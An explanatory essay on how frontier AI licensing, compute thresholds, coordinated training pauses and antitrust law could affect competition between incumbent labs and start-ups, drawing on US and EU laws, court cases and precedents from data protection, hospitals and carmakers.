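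A rule favours large firms more when its cost is fixed than when its cost grows with use. A safety report costs about the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Monitoring a model's activity costs more as use grows, so it takes a more similar share of each firm's revenue. A licence that mainly required monitoring would therefore discourage entry less than one that mainly required reports and tests.

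### Which firms the present laws cover

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), does so with two thresholds. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

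| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²³ for basic duties, more than 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue | Above $500 million for the main duties | No threshold |
| Duties of a small developer above the top compute threshold | A short report on each new model, and incident reports | All systemic-risk duties |

New York's law comes closest to a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, so the developer does not have to pass a test.

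The Act requires large firms to pay pro rata shares of the regulator's costs but doesn't specify what the shares are based on, which could matter to a firm that has only just become large. If the regulator cost $20 million a year and four firms split that equally, a firm with revenue of $500 million would pay 1% of its revenue. If they split it in proportion to revenue, and one of the other firms had revenue of $68 billion, the smaller firm would pay less than 0.03%.

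A revenue threshold exempts a start-up from licensing costs only until its revenue reaches the threshold. If crossing the $500 million line brought the full $50 million cost at once, a firm with a 15% profit margin would lose two-thirds of its profit. Such a firm might put off growing or sell itself to an incumbent. Lawmakers can make the increase in cost more gradual by adding intermediate tiers. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a draft House bill from June 2026 with one category for developers above $50 million in revenue and another for those above $500 million.

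The EU's law applies to much smaller firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, so training one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost roughly $10 million, which many start-ups could raise. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only below that threshold. Firms that adapt someone else's model are less affected, because the Commission treats them as its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

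The EU also gave models that were on its market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply, but gave newer models no grace period. This is a mild form of grandfathering, and it now gives little advantage because models that old are far behind the frontier.

The models above each of these thresholds are hard to count. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Epoch AI's tracking as of May 2026 to count three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from OpenAI and xAI, and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch count of 30 models above 10²⁵ by early 2025. On either count, the EU's rules cover several times as many models as the two states' laws.

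The states' compute threshold may also exempt some incumbents' models. If Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute is accurate, most of its 2026 models don't meet either state's definition of a frontier model. A newcomer with less efficient methods might need to exceed the threshold to build a model that was no better.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

Most published figures concern rules quite unlike a licence for frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both figures and attributes the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. That study appeared three years before the EU adopted the final Act, and before lawmakers revised it to deal with generative AI.

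These estimates differ widely when applied to a frontier model. On a $100 million training run, 17% would be $17 million, roughly 40 times €400,000. Both figures concern AI systems in general, so neither is a good guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for catastrophic risks.

California's estimate for another rule, which requires companies to assess privacy risks, is far lower. The state's economists expected each firm to spend 120 hours on the work in the first year at $56.40 an hour, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. That comes to $6,768 per firm, or about $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do it. A small cost per firm can therefore add up to a large cost for the economy. A frontier licence would probably be the opposite, with a high cost for a handful of firms.

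Critics of regulation often make their case without figures. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the pro-technology Abundance Institute, Chilson (2025) calls overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI because compliance costs burden small and new firms most. The argument is sound for fixed costs, though Chilson doesn't estimate them, and it is much weaker where the law exempts small firms. The $50 million in the example above exceeds every per-firm figure here, so it is best read as the cost of a strict licence with extensive testing.

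### The June 2026 proposal for testing modelled on aviation

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much stricter system than the state laws. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure is no longer enough and that government should treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

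The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The challenger in the earlier example earns $120 million a year, so it would escape the main duties in California and New York. But it spends $1.2 billion a year, and if more than $1 billion of that counted as research and development, the spending test would bring it under Anthropic's rules. A small start-up would be exempt, but a well-funded challenger, the kind most likely to reach the frontier, could face the same duties as OpenAI before it had much revenue to pay for them. This makes sense for safety, since having few customers doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous.

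Covered developers would have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment and give it access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. They would publish a new risk report at least every six months. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, so six months could be tight, and firms that already work with evaluators might well be served first. An agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random to stop developers from shopping around for lenient ones. This would also make it harder for incumbents to book the best evaluators.

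In his essay, Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards. The framework is more tentative about blocking models. It sets out options, including fines and a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court for these remedies. Under another, it could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk.

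Anthropic's framework only loosely resembles aviation certification. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, so the manufacturer bears the cost of any delay. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that had met its testing and reporting duties could release a model without prior approval, and the regulator would have to act to stop it. This would be much better for a start-up than a 90-day wait, although the start-up might still have to wait for an evaluator. The framework mainly governs release, so a government that wanted to end a training freeze in stages would have to extend it to training.

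Congress has been considering other versions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state AI laws. A separate Senate bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for at least 21 days, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. For the challenger above, a 21-day delay would cost about $65 million, compared with $283 million for 90 days.

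According to CSIS, versions of the California and New York bills required outside testing, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final texts. Illinois kept such a requirement in a law approved in 2026, which may provide the first direct evidence of what outside testing costs a new firm.

### Evidence from data protection and hospitals

Until such evidence exists, the best guide is what happened to entry under new rules in other fields. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, limits how firms may use personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines its effect on the firms that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The study tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date.

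In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to others. Both changes had faded in the overall market by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely. This suggests that customers unsure about a new rule may turn to established firms, at least for a while.

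Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied entry directly in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that consumers' long-run benefit from apps fell by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

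These large effects may overstate what a frontier licence would do. The data-protection law applied to small developers as well as large ones, while the American AI laws exempt small firms from most duties. Some apps also cost so little to make that even a modest compliance cost can outweigh the benefit of offering them. A firm that has raised billions to train a frontier model would not be deterred so easily. The law also took effect across the EU at once, so the researchers had to separate its effects from everything else that changed in the app market in 2018.

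A 2010 American rule on hospitals resembles a freeze more closely. Congress was concerned that doctors who owned hospitals might refer profitable patients to them, so the Affordable Care Act stopped doctors from referring patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to new hospitals in which they had a stake. Doctor-owned hospitals that had a Medicare agreement by the end of 2010 could keep receiving these referrals, but they generally could not add beds or operating rooms beyond their March 2010 numbers.

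In *The Affordable Care Act's Effects on the Formation, Expansion, and Operation of Physician-Owned Hospitals* (2016), Elizabeth Plummer and William Wempe found that the Act's rule on Medicare referrals had practically ended the creation of new doctor-owned hospitals in Texas but had a limited effect on existing ones. Few hospitals could do without Medicare patients, so the rule worked almost like a ban on entry.

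The case of doctor-owned hospitals shows how thoroughly a rule that exempts existing firms can block new ones. But other owners could still open hospitals, so the existing doctor-owned ones continued to face new competition. Under a training freeze that exempted only existing licence holders, those firms would face outside competition only from foreign developers and open-weight models already in circulation.

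### How a licence could help a new firm

Governments can lower the fixed cost of a licence by spreading the cost of testing across firms. Suppose $30 million of the $50 million goes on tests. If a public body tested models from both the $68 billion incumbent and the $100 million start-up, a levy of 0.09% of revenue would cover the $60 million bill. The start-up would pay $90,000 for its tests instead of $30 million, and its total cost would fall to about $20 million. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them financially independent of the developers they assess. Such a fund could also lower licensing costs for small firms if contributions depended on revenue.

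Regulators could also reduce testing requirements for firms that are catching up. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, as CSIS explains. Under a common ceiling, a challenger's model would often resemble one that an incumbent had sold for months. However, the challenger would need enough information about the incumbent's model to prove the similarity, and incumbents have little reason to provide it.

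A licence might also bring in customers. A bank that hesitates to give an unknown developer's model access to its records may be more willing if the model has passed the same official tests as Claude. Incumbents gain less from this, because customers already know them. But the effect would have to be large to pay for an expensive licence. If the start-up earning $100 million keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, it would have to double its sales to recover $50 million, or increase them by about 40% with shared testing.

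Customers will trust a licence only if they believe the regulator rejects unsafe models. But a regulator strict enough to earn that trust is also more likely to refuse a start-up a licence, or to take so long to decide that the start-up runs out of money.

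## Pause agreements between AI firms and competition law

AI firms could also agree among themselves to stop training, without waiting for a regulator. Such a pact closely resembles a cartel, in which competitors agree to compete less. Three cement makers might each agree to cut production by a fifth if the other two do the same, and customers would pay more for cement. In a pause agreement, each firm agrees to hold back its next model if its rivals hold back theirs. Customers wait longer for better models, and the firms save the cost of training them.

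The firms may sincerely want the pause for safety reasons. Anthropic gave such reasons for the conditional offer to slow down that it made in a June 2026 Anthropic Institute essay. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead would like such a pause to be possible, but he warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that under current law "Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against it".

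### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), and do not consider arguments that the prices were fair or the motives good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

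The choice of standard often decides the case. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff mainly has to prove that the firms made the agreement. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also show that it harmed competition, and the firms can reply that the agreement made a better product possible.

A pause agreement is formally a limit on output, so a court could well find it illegal per se. Courts make an exception for products that cannot exist unless competitors cooperate. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court judged limits on televised college football under the rule of reason because teams cannot stage games without agreeing on rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA. AI firms would find this exception hard to use, since they already sell competing models without any such agreement.

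Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, so the engineers could not argue that competition was the danger. AI firms defending a pause agreement on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

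Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought a model. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads the ruling more strictly and thinks it arguably stops courts and agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

Another possible route is an ethics rule against building unsafe AI. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that such a rule might get rule-of-reason review if it came from a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association, corrected a market failure, and did not directly affect prices or output. The last condition seems hard to meet if the rule stops firms from training models, and the paper does not argue that the rule would survive the review.

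### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers, once notified, do the same with their own similar models. Developers resume work once they have investigated the capability and met predefined safety thresholds.

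The requirement that other developers stop too matters most for market position. If only the firm with the failed model paused, its rivals could keep training until their own models failed, much as they could under a common ceiling. When everyone pauses, the leader keeps more of its lead. How much more depends on which models count as "similar", because a close rival could keep training and catch up if its model didn't count. The scheme also goes further than a training freeze, because one firm's failed test could force another firm to withdraw a product.

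A coordinated pause has a safety advantage over a pause by one firm. A firm that pauses alone after a failed test loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously or hide the result. If its rivals must pause too, it loses less by testing rigorously and disclosing failures.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead (2025) assesses the legal risk of each in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

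Under a voluntary approach, developers make no commitments and pause, if at all, under public pressure. The legal risk is low because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Courts have also accepted that firms in a concentrated market may watch and imitate one another without an agreement.

In a pausing agreement, developers agree by contract to have a third party test their models, to notify one another of failures, and to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat such an agreement as an ordinary output restriction and find it illegal per se.

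In a shared-auditor arrangement, developers sign no contracts with each other. Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor fails its model or a competitor's. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave little room for discretion. But one firm's failed test would still reduce its competitors' output. Courts can also infer an agreement between competitors from matching contracts with a middleman if each firm signed because it knew the others would. Felstead suggests exploring whether the auditor could qualify as a standard-setting body, since US law guarantees such bodies rule-of-reason review.

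A pause required by law does not violate antitrust law, because a firm that stops training to comply has not conspired with anyone.

A promise by one firm can also become an agreement between firms. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. Felstead notes that there might then be an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The charter is too vague about when the promise applies to assess this risk properly.

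### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

If two firms agreed to pause and each feared that the other would cheat, they would want a written trigger, a duty to report failed tests, inspections of each other's computing clusters and a penalty for breaking the deal. Felstead points out that the commitments and checks that make a pause effective are also evidence of the agreement and its terms. Leaving them out would strengthen the firms' legal defence, but then neither could trust the other to stop.

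The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers could all use that evidence to bring cases, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Even a firm that expected to win might not want to spend years in court.

On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the firms agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind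 for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the firms knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

The case looks weaker to the extent that the statements describe safety talks, which need not include any promise to slow down. The subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Damages would also be hard to calculate, because subscribers would have to show what they lost by not having a model that nobody trained. But if public statements are enough to get the case to trial, executives may hesitate to publicly discuss even a lawful pause.

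### Two cases of carmakers holding back technology

Competition authorities have previously accused firms of jointly delaying a technology. In January 1969, the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog controls. The complaint alleged that the companies had conspired since 1953 not to compete on pollution-control devices, partly by sharing patents and by installing devices only on agreed dates.

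According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from four outside companies, which triggered a requirement for the 1966 models. The carmakers were able to meet it with their own systems.

The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license patents free of charge. Since there was no trial, no court decided whether good reasons could have justified a joint delay.

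The European Commission's case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group ended in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank allows more thorough cleaning between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the three companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges at regular technical meetings. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it.

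The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. All three acknowledged their part. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets.

The European case is the more worrying precedent for AI firms. EU law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and an agreement to delay training appears to do that. A waiver from the US Congress would not protect the firms in Europe, where fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual revenue. EU law allows agreements that bring consumers enough benefit and leave enough competition, but the firms would have to prove both.

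The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers held back something that would have reduced harm to the public, whereas AI firms would hold back something they think might increase it. This strong moral difference might help the AI firms in Europe, but under the engineers' case it would probably carry little weight in the US. The smog case also suggests that if a firm outside the pact trained a stronger model without trouble, the members would find it harder to argue that safety had required them to wait.

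The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. Sharing safety tests probably carries much less legal risk for AI firms than agreeing on training dates. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead expects more legal uncertainty when firms share unreleased models and private safety research.

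### Could firms simply slow down by themselves?

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the firms don't need an antitrust waiver. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them in September that they are the frontier, so they can just "agree not to build it". He told them to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and objected to their calls for an approval process. He would rely on product liability and market pressure to discipline the firms.

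Sacks is right that a firm may lawfully slow down by itself. But if the two chief executives took his words literally and agreed with each other not to build superintelligence, section 1 would cover the agreement.

The Anthropic Institute's June essay had already made the main argument against relying on separate pauses, which is that a pause by one firm "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that a pause is meant to allow. The pause could even make things worse if the new leader were less careful.

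A firm that pauses alone loses more of its lead the longer it stops. In the earlier example of a 7-point lead, the leader would keep two thirds of it after two months and none after six. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that firms will stop some training alone for a few weeks. Sacks's answer therefore works for short pauses but is much weaker for pauses long enough to solve hard safety problems.

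### What US officials have offered

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was at least as sceptical as Sacks. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He described this as his personal opinion. The Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption has had some support in Congress, where senators sought to add one to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

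Formal guidance is scarce. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained. The agencies later opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and were still working on it in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

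Firms can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. According to an article in Just Security, these reviews often take months, which is too long when the need is urgent. Neither the letter nor the opinion would stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

Most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance without an exemption seems reasonable for joint testing, where the main problem is legal uncertainty. It would help less with a joint pause, because agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court on what counts as a defence.

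The White House did broker a different kind of agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

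- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The two-page accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers limits how much a firm may train or when, so the accord should have little direct effect on which firm leads. The meetings matter more because they give six large companies a regular chance to discuss how they develop AI.

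### Private pact, brokered agreement or statute

A pause would affect the market differently depending on who arranged it:

| | Private agreement | Government-brokered agreement | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Firms that choose to sign | Firms that officials invite and that accept | Every firm the law covers, willing or not |
| Who sets the terms | The signatories | Officials and signatories together | Legislators and regulators |
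| Price competition | Continues unless the firms collude, which regular contact makes easier | The same, though officials can supervise the contact | Continues, and firms have no need to meet |
| Antitrust risk | High | Still substantial without an exemption | None for obeying the law |

A private agreement to pause leaves outsiders free to train, so its members could lose their lead. They would therefore want strong challengers either to join or to be held back. If they jointly refused to sell a challenger computing power, they would risk a second antitrust case, for a boycott. Existing industry bodies are a poor guide to who would join. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several large developers share safety information, includes neither start-ups nor SpaceXAI, according to Just Security.

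Members of a pause agreement could also write terms that favour themselves. If three of four firms had just finished a large training run, they would have reason to start the pause at once, while the fourth was still behind. A government broker could insist on a fairer date, but it could also favour the companies it had invited. No start-ups were among the accord's six signatories, although standards that the signatories develop could later become law.

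A private pact to pause training could harm customers most through its effect on prices. Firms that already met to check on one another's training would be tempted to discuss prices too, since a price war could wipe out what they gained from pausing. They could reduce this danger by having an independent inspector collect the data and tell them only whether each firm had complied.

Government involvement does not make an agreement legal. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies would not have been immune even if federal officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. A pause brokered by the government would therefore still need protection from Congress, and if Congress had to act anyway, it could simply require the pause.

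Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. It would bind domestic challengers that had never agreed to stop, so incumbents would not have to worry about those firms overtaking them. It would also let firms pause without negotiating with one another. Firms could campaign for the statute together. Since a 1961 case in which railroads had lobbied for laws that hurt truckers, the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek legislation jointly, even when their aim is to harm a rival.

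## Incumbents' support for licensing and the regulatory-capture objection

US law lets competitors lobby together, even to harm a rival, so the firms that would profit from a statute freezing or licensing frontier training could be the first to ask for it. Many critics think this is already happening and call it regulatory capture, the steering of regulation to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. The leading labs have asked for binding rules, but they have also fought some that lawmakers proposed.

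### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He also wanted the licensing agency to be able to revoke licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

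OpenAI was less keen on strict rules in Europe. According to *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, it lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the EU AI Act's "high risk" category, which carries strict duties. By May 2025, Altman's tone had changed in Washington too, and he joined executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave in urging senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) calls this a notable shift for some of them. In June 2026, Altman asked Congress to pay for the testing of AI models but not to make their release depend on official approval. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes this as consistent with OpenAI's earlier resistance to such approvals, but the request is hard to reconcile with the licences he suggested in 2023.

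In July 2026, he partly returned to his earlier position. He said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and he talked with the White House about building the tools for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The government could then decide whether to use them. Leaving the decision to officials would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a private pact, but it would give every lab a strong reason to influence those officials.

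### Anthropic and two California bills

Anthropic has asked for regulation more consistently, though not every version of it. The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes it as baseline documentation and review requirements for the largest companies, covering a very narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, fought it anyway. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a challenger, supported it.

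Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, counts Anthropic among the bill's opponents but omits its later position. Anthropic first asked legislators for changes to the bill, including the removal of pre-harm enforcement. After they made some of these changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the disclosure law now in force, which Lansing considers far weaker.

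Anthropic has since called for much stricter regulation. By June 2026, Amodei wanted the federal government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, which goes well beyond SB 53 and beyond what OpenAI was asking for that month.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists the order among the ways governments have weakened oversight of the industry.

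By July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). However, Amodei thinks federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, while OpenAI has described in detail how federal law should override state laws.

It is unclear whether a firm seeking protection from competitors should want Congress to override state AI laws. Complying with fifty different sets of rules is a fixed cost that an incumbent can afford more easily than a start-up, so such a firm might prefer to keep the state rules. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so incumbents would save the most if Congress overrode those laws and put little in their place.

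### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a different kind of regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI firms would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

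The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". At first, labs would voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, labs would have to pass them to sell such a model in the US. Other models, including those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. An organisation funded mostly by incumbents could therefore end up deciding how fast they and their closest rivals may advance.

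The plan was popular with the firms it would regulate. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports praise from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence, thought it better than direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the Trump administration was reportedly considering a similar body, and Hassabis hoped to have one running by the end of the year.

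Such wide approval could mean that the plan is sensible or that the firms expect it to be comfortable. FINRA's record gives some reason to worry. It labelled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although an outside consultancy cited by Kahn had identified at least 13 that deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief also thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Fines of that size would matter much more to a start-up than to Google.

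### Political spending

Money from the AI industry goes to both sides of the argument over regulation. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI rules, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. The group spent some of its money supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a race for Congress. Bores lost to a fellow Democrat, who benefited when a rival group, Leading the Future, attacked Bores. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups.

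OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Anthropic's $40 million in donations is more than that total. It is a large exception to the claim, made to POGO by an advocate of AI regulation, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

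These sums are small for the companies involved. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $40 million in a little over five hours. A firm that cared only about profit could easily justify the expense for even a small chance of keeping out a competitor. A firm sincerely worried about safety could easily justify it too, so the amount spent is weak evidence of motive.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

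The economist George Stigler gave the capture objection its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that the state's power to compel people is valuable and that industries compete to use it, rejecting the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry may seek subsidies, barriers to new firms, restrictions on substitutes for its product, or help in keeping prices up.

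Industries often win rules that favor them because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread over many customers. Suppose a rule lets four equal AI firms collect an extra $680 million a year from 100 million customers. Each firm gains $170 million a year, enough to fund a lot of lobbying, while each customer loses $6.80, too little to justify the time it takes to read draft legislation.

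One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares from 1938. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson points out that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, an airline that flew the main long-distance routes. A training freeze could similarly protect incumbents if it kept challengers from building competitive models.

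But the board was an economic regulator, and other officials certified aircraft and airlines as safe. After Congress abolished the controls on routes and fares in 1978, safety certification continued and new airlines entered the market quickly. The airline example is therefore strong evidence against letting a regulator decide how many competitors a market needs, but much weaker evidence against safety tests that any competent firm can pass.

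### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains little about people who support a rule for moral reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added them to the theory in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit because the legal shops are closed. Politicians can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups need not cooperate.

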